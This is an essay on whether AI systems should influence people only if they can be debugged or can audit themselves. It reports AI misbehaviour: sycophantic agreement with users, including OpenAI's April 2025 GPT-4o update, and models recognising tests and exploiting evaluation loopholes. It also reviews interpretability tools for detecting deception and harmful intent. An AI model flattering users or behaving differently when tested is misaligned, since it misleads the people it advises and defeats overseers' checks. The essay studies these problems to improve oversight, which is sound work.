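# Debugging and Self-Inspection as Conditions for Trusting AI Systems with Influence over People

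## The proposal and the background it needs

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers use these models to build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people consult about illness, debt, work and law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose writing team included more than 100 independent experts, reports that almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems in their daily lives. Yet the companies that make the models cannot explain in any detail why a model gives one answer and not another.

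One response is to put a condition on use: an AI system should have influence over people only if humans can debug it, or if it can audit its own reasoning reliably. Debugging means finding a fault, tracing it to its cause, repairing it, and checking that the repair broke nothing else. A self-audit is a system's own check of its reasoning for faults, with or without tools that read its internal states. The proposal rests on four premises:

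1. A system should have influence over people only if those responsible for it have good reason to trust it.
2. For present systems, good behaviour in tests does not supply that reason.
3. What would supply it is the ability to find and repair faults, exercised by humans or by the system itself.
4. Neither ability is yet good enough.

If all four premises are true, many present systems have influence that they should not have. Better tools might eventually make premise 4 false. Premise 1 concerns good reason to trust a system, not users' confidence in it, which a fault can increase.

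### Four kinds of influence

Who can catch an AI system's mistakes depends on the kind of influence the system has. Advice is the mildest kind, since the person who asks for it decides what to do and can ask somebody else first. With persuasion, whoever runs the system wants the person to believe or do something in particular, which puts pressure on the same judgement that protects people taking advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds documented real-world cases of manipulation with AI, though not yet widespread use.

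Companionship influences people through attachment over weeks or months, even if no single message contains an error. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, according to the same report, and a small share of them show patterns of increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. Nobody could find these patterns by marking individual replies right or wrong.

The fourth kind is decisions about people. A caseworker or lender acts on the system's output, and the person affected may never interact with the system. That caseworker or lender is the safeguard but is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. The law already imposes something like the proposal on some of these decisions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, gives the example of mortgage assessments in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025):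 where the law requires an explanation for each decision, a lender cannot use a model that nobody can explain.

### An advice line with a hidden fault

A language model takes calls on a hypothetical public advice line for health and benefits. It answers plain questions about the rules correctly, but when callers reveal what they already believe, it tends to agree. Its operators do not know about this fault.

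Researchers call this sycophancy and have studied several forms of it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false factual claims, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, and not questioning how they frame a request for advice. The first and last would cause most of the harm on an advice line. If a caller wrongly thinks her savings rule her out of a benefit and the model agrees, she never claims money she was entitled to. The model might also agree with a caller who wrongly thinks his savings don't count, and he would then claim the benefit and have to pay it back months later.

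Neither caller is likely to notice the fault. They called because they did not know the rules, so they cannot check the answer, and the harm comes long after the call. Each caller also hears only one conversation, and the fault is a difference between the two, so nobody can see it without comparing them.

People also enjoy being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared sycophantic with non-sycophantic answers in hypothetical scenarios and in live conversations. In both settings, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more. An authority that judged its advice line by caller satisfaction would therefore probably mistake sycophancy for an improvement.

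*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), however, cites experiments in which sycophancy lowered trust when the assistant was also very friendly, because users found so much agreement inauthentic or manipulative. Callers might well notice sycophancy in a model that gushed, but it would be harder to notice in one that calmly gave reasons for agreeing. The "hard-sycophantic" assistant in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) was instructed to look for reasons why the user may be right and to back down whenever the user objects. A caller who tests such a model by pushing back gets a revised answer, which is easy to mistake for open-mindedness.

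### Why there is no faulty line to find

A conventional benefits calculator has a line of code that compares the applicant's savings with a limit. If the limit is wrong, a programmer can find the line, correct it and rerun the tests. A language model has no such line to correct, because nobody wrote its behaviour as code.

A model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers and outputs one number. A unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where f is a fixed simple function and w₁, w₂ and b are numbers set by training. These trained numbers are called weights. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same from one call to the next. The units' outputs for a particular input are called activations, and they change with every word the caller says. A tendency to agree with callers is somehow present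 in the weights, while each instance of agreeing happens in the activations.

Training sets the weights by trial and correction. The network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word. An algorithm then measures the error, usually as −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. The error is close to zero when p is close to 1, and it grows as p falls. The algorithm works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Nobody decides what a given weight is for. Amodei, borrowing a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah, says such systems are "grown more than they are built".

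The model has source code, but the code describes only the arithmetic and would be the same with or without the fault.

A network trained in this way continues texts. To make it a useful assistant, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behaviour, often on people's ratings of its answers. The fault on the advice line could easily enter at this stage without anyone intending it, since raters like agreement as much as callers do. The forum essay *Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?* describes a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found sycophancy in all five of the assistants it tested. Human raters, and the automated raters that developers train to imitate them, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Fine-tuning on such preferences moves the weights towards agreement and leaves no record of which behaviour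 it changed.

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is not a reliable substitute for the missing source code. Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* cites many studies which found that such explanations are not guaranteed to reflect how the model reached its decision. On the advice line, the chain of thought might set out the savings rules, weigh them and arrive at the caller's own opinion without mentioning that the caller's remark had changed the result.

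### Testing from outside and looking inside

Testers can examine such a model with black-box or white-box methods. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. A tester types questions and reads the replies, along with any chain of thought the developer makes visible. White-box methods also use the model's weights or activations. A developer can apply both to its own model, but an authority that rents a model over the internet can usually use only black-box methods unless it negotiates more access. This matters for premise 3 because the people responsible for the advice line may not be able to debug it.

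Researchers can have white-box access to a model without understanding it. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Eric Ho, stresses that researchers have complete access to a model's weights and activations, so everything is observable "if we just knew how to look". Interpretability research looks for ways to explain a model's behaviour from these weights and activations. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has a stake in whether this research succeeds.

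Black-box testing can find the fault on the advice line if somebody thinks of the right test. Neutral questions would miss the fault, since the model answers those correctly, but asking each question twice, once with each belief attached, would reveal it. The difficulty is that testers have to guess in advance which faults to look for.

Test results can also be unreliable even for the faults that testers do look for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. It adds that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves differently when its input looks like a test can pass any number of tests and still have the fault in real use.

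Something close to the running example happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users to an extreme degree and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the update before release, but the problem became clear only from users' reports. Goodfire presents the episode as a case for white-box tools. But the essay also mentions that OpenAI's expert testers, who could only converse with the model, had said before the release that its behaviour felt "off". The incident is good evidence for premise 2, that a model can pass its tests and still be faulty. It is weaker evidence that only inspecting the model's internals would have helped, because the testers had raised their concern without doing so and OpenAI released the update anyway.

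### Who argues for it, and who doubts it

Amodei gives the best-known version of the human half of premise 3. He wants developers to be able to give a model a "brain scan" before they deploy it, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. He compares this to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a treatment and scanning again. He distrusts tests from outside the model because they are meant to detect deceit, among other things, and a deceitful system's answers are poor evidence of its honesty. He adds that developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on the results of the scan, because the training might teach it to produce good scans, and the scan would then no longer be an independent check.

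Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach this standard within five to ten years, and said Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He did not ask for a ban in the meantime. He thought it was too early for governments to require such scans, and that each advance in interpretability was useful even if it fell short of the standard. The "only if" in the proposal is stricter than anything he asked for.

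Conjecture, an AI company, wants to change how people build AI systems. Its roadmap for 2025 and beyond retells a story from a former employee of the database company Oracle. Nobody there understood all of the database's code, so changing a single line meant running millions of tests, which took days, and then dealing with thousands of failures. Conjecture argues that AI developers are worse off, because Oracle's engineers could at least test one part of the program in isolation. It also argues that neural networks make blame harder to assign. If a social network's program contained a line that demoted posts by an ethnic minority, a court could find the line and the person who wrote it, but a neural network can have the same effect with no such line and no obvious person to blame.

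As a remedy, it proposes confining the neural network to small steps inside ordinary, readable code. An advice line built this way might use a language model only to extract the amount of the caller's savings from what the caller says, and use conventional software to compare that amount with the limit. The caller's opinion would then never reach the part that works out the answer. This approach is attractive for benefits rules because they are already written down. It is much less clear how the approach would work for a caller who describes a vague pain, and Conjecture itself calls the more ambitious research in its plan highly speculative.

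The self-audit half of the premise also has a history. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) said that a trustworthy system should be able to recount the reasoning behind any answer, and that follow-up questions should lead to first principles and facts of known origin. *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) observed that people's ability to reflect on and regulate themselves can be a key reason others find them trustworthy. Li turns the idea into a research programme. Her example is a medical model that shifts its diagnosis towards whatever the user suggests, a fault much like the one on the advice line. She wants developers to train such a model until it reports that the user's suggestion is influencing its diagnosis, and until the report changes to match when the behaviour changes.

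Some of this work is under way. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that causes fine-tuned models to state the behaviours they learned. The standing worry about any self-audit is that it is circular. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes an agent's reflections as "only as reliable as the agent's own diagnosis". If the advice line's model can still see the caller's opinion when it rechecks its answer, the tendency that biased the first answer can also bias the second.

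Most of the doubts concern premise 3. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) expects neither interpretability nor black-box methods to give high reliability for systems far more capable than people, though he thinks interpretability is worth having as one of several safeguards. David Manheim objects to the self-audit half, arguing that a model able to inspect and modify itself would be more dangerous and harder to oversee. Some deny that trust needs inspection at all. Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI* points out that people come to trust one another through repeated exchanges, without examining each other's neurons.

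## When trust in a system requires looking inside it

Whether trust requires inspection depends on what trust is, and people often confuse trust with reliance and trustworthiness. A person relies on something when they act in a way that will go badly if it fails. Trust is the attitude of expecting the thing to work and no longer checking it. Trustworthiness is a property of the thing itself, namely how well it would do what someone trusts it to do.

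*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) mentions heart patients who take their own pulse after receiving a pacemaker and only gradually come to trust it. These patients rely on the pacemaker from the first day because their hearts need it, but they trust it once they stop taking their pulse. The pacemaker's trustworthiness depends on its battery and circuit, not on the patients' confidence.

Trust can therefore be too high or too low. The pilots of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter had failed, and the plane crashed. The captain of the Costa Concordia trusted the ship's computer too little, left its route and hit a reef. Premise 1 of the proposal requires good reason to trust, which means evidence of trustworthiness. The dispute over premises 2 and 3 is whether a record of good behaviour can be that evidence, or whether somebody also has to be able to find and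 repair faults.

### The case for judging systems by their record

Doctors have long used some drugs without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anybody understood how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good reason to use both drugs because patients got better.

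Plausible explanations have led to harmful treatments. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, and the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. The organisers stopped it early because the people taking the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths than the comparison group. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though they are usually based on a theory of the disease. If a hospital rejects an accurate diagnostic program for a less accurate one that its doctors can understand, it will misdiagnose more patients.

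A well-known case from pneumonia care looks like a counterexample. Researchers found that a neural network that predicted patients' risk of death ranked people with asthma as safer than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved lives. But a hospital that used the network to decide who could go home would have sent away some of the patients who most needed treatment. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. A defender of behavioural records can answer that the network correctly predicted what it was trained to predict, and that nobody had tested it on the decision to send people home. That is fair, but a trial of that decision might have revealed the fault by harming patients, whereas inspection can reveal it before anyone is harmed.

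Shen generalizes the argument from medicine. Trusting an AI system always means trusting it to do something, so the user should first write a "contract" that specifies the inputs the system will receive, the tasks it must perform and the standard for success. The system's trustworthiness is then P(S = 1 | B), the probability that it meets the contract (S = 1) given the available evidence about its behaviour (B).

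Shen next distinguishes four levels of access to a model. At the first, people do not know that the model exists. At the second, they know about it but can run it only to a limited extent. At the third, they can run it as often as they like on any input, and at the fourth, they can also understand how it works. Shen argues that the third level is enough for trust, and interpretability is therefore unnecessary, because users can test whatever the contract demands by running the model and measuring the result.

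Shen also denies that looking inside a system is sufficient for trusting it. Programmers can read every line of a conventional program, and they still test it before they use it. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about his own code, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." Explanations can also misdescribe the model, so users must decide whether to trust the explanation too. In research that Shen cites, people trusted transparent models more, even when these performed worse, and were less able to correct the models' mistakes.

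An authority cannot debug the human advisers who answer its telephones, and asking them how they reached an answer is of limited help. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, point to decades of psychological research on confabulation, in which people give plausible but false accounts of their own choices without meaning to deceive. They argue that people cope with this by testing one another, asking what would change if an assumption were different and noticing when today's answer contradicts yesterday's. Chater and Myers want users to question AI systems in the same way, both before release and throughout their use.

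### How far the comparisons hold

Shen's argument is sound for a tester who has a clear contract, plenty of realistic inputs and unlimited use of the model. Shen concedes that reaching trust this way can take enormous effort, and that interpretability helps when the contract is vague or the data are scarce. "Give sound health advice to whoever calls" is a vague contract. The argument also treats the model as a fixed function that returns the same output for the same input, provided the tester controls its random numbers. An authority that rents a model over the internet usually controls neither the random numbers nor the model version. Shen ranks access through a rate-limited web service second-lowest, below the level the argument requires.

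Inspection is also better at exposing faults than at proving their absence. In one of Shen's examples, researchers found that an image classifier recognised chocolate sauce partly by the spoon next to it. They could then predict, before collecting any such pictures, that it would fail on sauce without a spoon and on spoons without sauce. But even a long list of similar discoveries would not establish that the classifier works, and Shen is right that somebody has to try it to find out.

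The comparison with drugs holds only under the conditions that apply to drugs. A trial measures survival or recurrence, which do not depend on whether the patient liked the treatment. The tablet in the pharmacy contains the same compound as the tablet in the trial, and the regulator approves it for specified uses. The advice line meets none of these conditions unless the authority imposes them.

Human advisers differ from the model in ways that matter more than their opacity. Chater and Myers admit that people can interpret one another partly because they share a cognitive architecture and an evolutionary history, and that a system might pass every conversational check and still be unreliable. A model's bad habit also reaches every caller, whereas an adviser who agrees too readily misleads only the people she speaks to, and her colleague may give other callers the right answer. Cross-examination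 is a poor test for sycophancy, since a sycophantic model tends to back down when challenged.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the authority tests its model on n conversations and finds no failures. Suppose also that each conversation fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so large that this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be very surprising, and the authority can rule out that value of p with 95% confidence. To find the boundary, set

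(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so that n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which leaves p ≈ 3/n.

A thousand conversations without a failure bound the failure rate at about three in a thousand. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million conversations, all without a failure, because one failure in n conversations raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Even with that bound, a service that holds 100 million conversations a day could fail in 100 of them each day without contradicting the test.

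Such a service holds three million conversations in about 43 minutes, but someone has to judge each one. At five minutes each, that would take 250,000 hours, or about 140 years of full-time work. The bound is also an average over all callers. If one caller in a thousand is suicidal, three million conversations include about 3,000 from suicidal callers, and finding no failures among those would bound the failure rate for that group at only one in a thousand.

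Engineers faced this problem in software for aircraft and nuclear plants long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years.

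One shortcut for estimating reliability is to repair each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to less than 0.001 after six. On the fitted trend, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

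Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely in use and that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. An advice line is closer to this exception than to a flight controller, since its developers can simulate thousands of calls at once. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also check whether each output is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. When the outputs are advice, checking them is most of the work of testing.

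Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that software in the most critical roles usually lacked a rigorous demonstration of reliability. Bishop accepts in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but says the bound is in practice too high for systems such as those that control aircraft.

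*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how passengers nevertheless fly safely. Someone who knows only that a system has run for n hours without failure should give about even odds that it will run for another n. If engineers have also examined the design thoroughly enough to be 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same n hours can support an expectation of about 10n more. Aviation gets its confidence from this combination of understanding and testing. An authority that cannot examine its model cannot justify the longer expectation in this way.

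An advice line does not need the reliability of a flight controller, and its target might be one serious error in a thousand calls. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that verifying even this is very demanding, because the testers must sample accurately from the system's real uses and judge every result correctly.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI

The 3/n calculation requires tests that represent real use. Before launch the authority has no real calls to its model, so its staff write questions or reuse calls made to human advisers. But people may tell a machine things they would hide from a person, or paste in a letter and ask what it means. Real use also changes after testing, for instance when a new benefit opens or a newspaper prints a false story about the savings limit. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. When that happens, even perfectly representative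 questions would not show how the model behaves in real use.

The testers must also be able to see failures. A crash is visible, but if a misled caller never claims a benefit, neither the authority's records nor a count of complaints would show it. Someone therefore has to establish the right answer independently. The authority can do this for benefits rules, though it takes resources. The right answer about a vague pain may emerge only months later, and it is not clear what the right answer would be for a person's growing attachment to a companion app.

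A clean record can justify trust only if the system stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in the year after its launch. Each update involved new fine-tuning, so one version's clean record did not automatically carry over to the next. Developers can also change a model's behaviour overnight, without training, by editing its standing instructions. Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes a constant failure rate, and they note that testing becomes even harder if the rate changes.

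The 3/n bound assumes independent trials, but all copies of a model have the same weights, so a question that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. The bound still holds if the authority draws its test conversations at random from real use. It fails if testers write 300 variants of each of 10,000 questions and count them as three million independent trials. In the worst case, when all the variants of a question give the same result, they provide only as much evidence as 10,000 trials, and the bound is three in ten thousand.

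Because every copy of the model has the same weights, failures can also happen all at once. An average of 100 failures a day may mean 100 unconnected callers every day, or none for a year and then 36,500 in one day because a rule changed and every copy gave the old answer. Human advisers would make mistakes that day too, but probably not all the same one. The authority also can't get an independent second opinion by asking another copy of the model. Butler and Finelli made a related criticism of systems that run several separately written programs and take a vote. They argued that nobody could show that the programs fail independently, even when different teams write them.

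### When the listener is the safeguard

These difficulties would also apply to a system that controls a pump. Influence over people adds another, because the person best placed to notice an error is often the person whose mind the system is changing. An engineer can check a pump with an independent pressure gauge, but a caller relies on her own judgement, which the conversation affects.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of how strong this effect can be. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the team, based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then talked to either a human persuader or an AI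 system instructed to persuade them with information, without being told which, and rated the position again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

The human persuaders had cash incentives and, in most groups, time to prepare. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

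| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent two four-hour coaching sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. They did not improve by a statistically significant amount. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

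The unconstrained AI wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, while the slowed version made about 12. The number of claims seems to have mattered more than their accuracy. Across the groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%.

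Participants were also poor at judging whether claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones. An automated system did the fact-checking, and its errors may have weakened the first correlation. Even so, the result suggests that users can't be relied on to catch a model's mistakes during the conversation.

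The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the change in attitudes faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. But someone who forgoes a benefit because of one conversation may lose the money even if she later changes her mind. People who consult a model every week also return to it before the effect has faded.

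These experiments used systems instructed to persuade and paid volunteers, so they do not show that an ordinary advice model shifts its callers' opinions this much by accident. The authors also note that people may respond differently to friends or doctors they already trust. The finding about accuracy still applies to the advice line, since a caller who cannot recognise false claims from a persuader has no obvious way to recognise them from an adviser. The authors conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion may depend less on its audiences than on the people who build and deploy it.

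### What OpenAI measured before the April 2025 update

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows how this can corrupt a behavioural record. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

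Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its standard sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who had the update with those of other users. The users with the update seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers sensed a problem but did not explicitly call it sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impression, and later called this the wrong decision.

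The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Adding users to the A/B test would not have helped, because the test measured approval, which sycophancy raises. The useful warning came from people who were paid to examine the model and had no personal problem they wanted it to solve. Ordinary users objected within days, but the flattery was crude, and a milder version might have lasted much longer.

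The company responded mainly with better ways of judging behaviour from the outside. It committed to adding sycophancy tests to the release process, giving more weight to expert testers, and letting concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

### Roles that a record can support

A record of a system's behaviour can be enough to justify trusting it when someone other than the user can check the results soon afterwards, the system doesn't change between testing and use, and each failure does limited, reversible harm. Reading the savings figure from a bank statement meets these conditions. Staff can check 30,000 statements by hand, and if the model has made no mistakes, the authority can put an upper bound of about one in ten thousand on its error rate. Screening photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease can also qualify, because specialists can diagnose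 the same patients independently. It would be wrong to withhold an accurate screening program until somebody had explained its weights.

Plain questions about benefits rules also belong here, but on stricter terms. The authority can work out the right answers itself, ask versions of each question in which the caller states opposite beliefs, and repeat the tests whenever the rules or the model change. These tests would catch the advice line's sycophancy about savings, but they would not show how the model responds to a frightened caller whose question nobody anticipated.

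For decisions about people, the authority can have caseworkers judge a random sample of cases without seeing the model's output. Their verdicts would reveal wrongly refused claims that nobody appealed. A sample of practical size can support a claim about the average error rate, but it cannot rule out a rare fault that hits one small group of claimants all at once. A record of past performance is therefore not enough where a wrong refusal could leave someone homeless before an appeal is heard. Blackman's 2025 review of the debate over explainability in medicine similarly finds the case against autonomous black-box systems compelling, but does not extend it to all unexplained medical AI.

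A record is weakest for open-ended health advice, companionship, and any system meant to persuade. Premise 2 is true for these roles because the outcomes come late or are hard to define, and because a fault can also distort the user's satisfaction.

Premise 3 does not follow from that. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot justify confidence in critical systems, but they also think it is currently infeasible to understand an AI model well enough to supply what testing can't. They would place as little trust as possible in the model and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can verify. This approach, like Conjecture's plan, works far better for enforcing a savings limit than for assessing a worried caller's symptoms.

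## How researchers read a model's internal states

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can understand a model well enough, partly because they doubt the available tools. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer has a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. Researchers treat each list as a vector, h. White-box tools turn h into something a person can use, from a single score to several paragraphs of English. The paragraphs are easier to read than the scores but harder to verify.

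### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that answers one question about an activation. Suppose the developer of the advice line wants to know whether the model has registered that a caller already holds an opinion. The developer collects conversations in which callers reveal an opinion and conversations in which they don't, records the model's activations during both, and adjusts the numbers w and b until

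p = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 when there is an opinion and close to 0 when there isn't. The product w · h multiplies each number in h by the matching number in w and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. If h were just (2, −1), w were (1.5, 0.5) and b were −1, the total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p would be about 0.82.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a probe that was nearly perfect at detecting when users were asking for help with something harmful. The tests included jailbreaks, which are wordings that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, and none of these were in the probe's training examples. The tests also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

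In the same project, the harmful and harmless examples came from different collections with different formatting, including whether a prompt ended in brackets. A probe could have scored well by detecting brackets rather than harmfulness, so the team had to make the formatting uniform. Probes are also limited to detecting the properties their builders chose to look for.

Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present in an activation, not that the model uses it. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that their model might have no single concept of harmful intent and the probe might be combining many other concepts. On the advice line, the caller's opinion is part of the text, so it is almost certainly present in the activations of any competent model. A probe for that opinion would succeed even on a model that ignored it completely.

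### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to list the concepts in an activation without choosing them in advance. An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. The sparse kind approximates an activation as a sum,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a direction fixed by training and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises the network for using many directions at once, so nearly all the f values are zero for any given activation. Researchers call the directions features. They then look at the texts in which a feature is strongest and give it a name.

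In 2023 and 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used sparse autoencoders to find many features that seemed to match recognisable concepts, and the method became the most popular in the field. But these autoencoders are trained only to rebuild a model's activations from a few features, so the features need not mean anything to a person. The labels people give the features can also be wrong. A feature labelled "agreement" might respond instead to polite phrasing, which often accompanies agreement, and so fail to detect agreement that is bluntly worded.

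Later tests were discouraging. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the features from these networks scored about as well on standard measures of interpretability as features from trained networks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

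Google DeepMind's team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and used the harmful-intent task to test whether the investment was justified. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse when run on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

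The autoencoders did help the team notice the formatting problem in its data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, reports similar successes at finding bad data, but the simpler methods it tested achieved them too. Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour. Their results came from one task, and an autoencoder might do better on another. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a list of features as complete. A model may be sycophantic even if no feature on the list looks like sycophancy.

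By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had changed its approach more broadly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a shift from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on problems that matter for safety, with progress measured on tasks that have checkable results. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its chain of thought or training a probe, and developing more complicated ones only when these fail. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

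This pragmatic turn lowers the standard that premise 3 would have to meet. Debugging the advice line might require only a reliable way to detect and correct one kind of error. But a pragmatic tool gives no assurance about faults that nobody has defined a task for, and those faults were the reason to look inside the model.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram meant to show how a model got from a particular prompt to its answer. It shows which features contributed to which others and to the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a 2025 example in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the model answered "Austin".

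The graph was still a hypothesis, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by replacing the Texas feature with one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". This kind of intervention can show that a model uses a feature, not just that the feature is present. If the Texas feature had played no part in producing the answer, replacing it would not have changed the answer.

Researchers cannot draw the graph from the original model, so they train a more readable substitute to imitate it and draw the graph from that. This is the main source of error, because the substitute can produce the same outputs through different internal steps, in which case the graph explains the wrong system. Šekrst and Geld accept that the Dallas experiment reduces this worry, because the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model. They also point out that each graph takes so much human effort that nobody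 could draw one for every conversation on a busy service.

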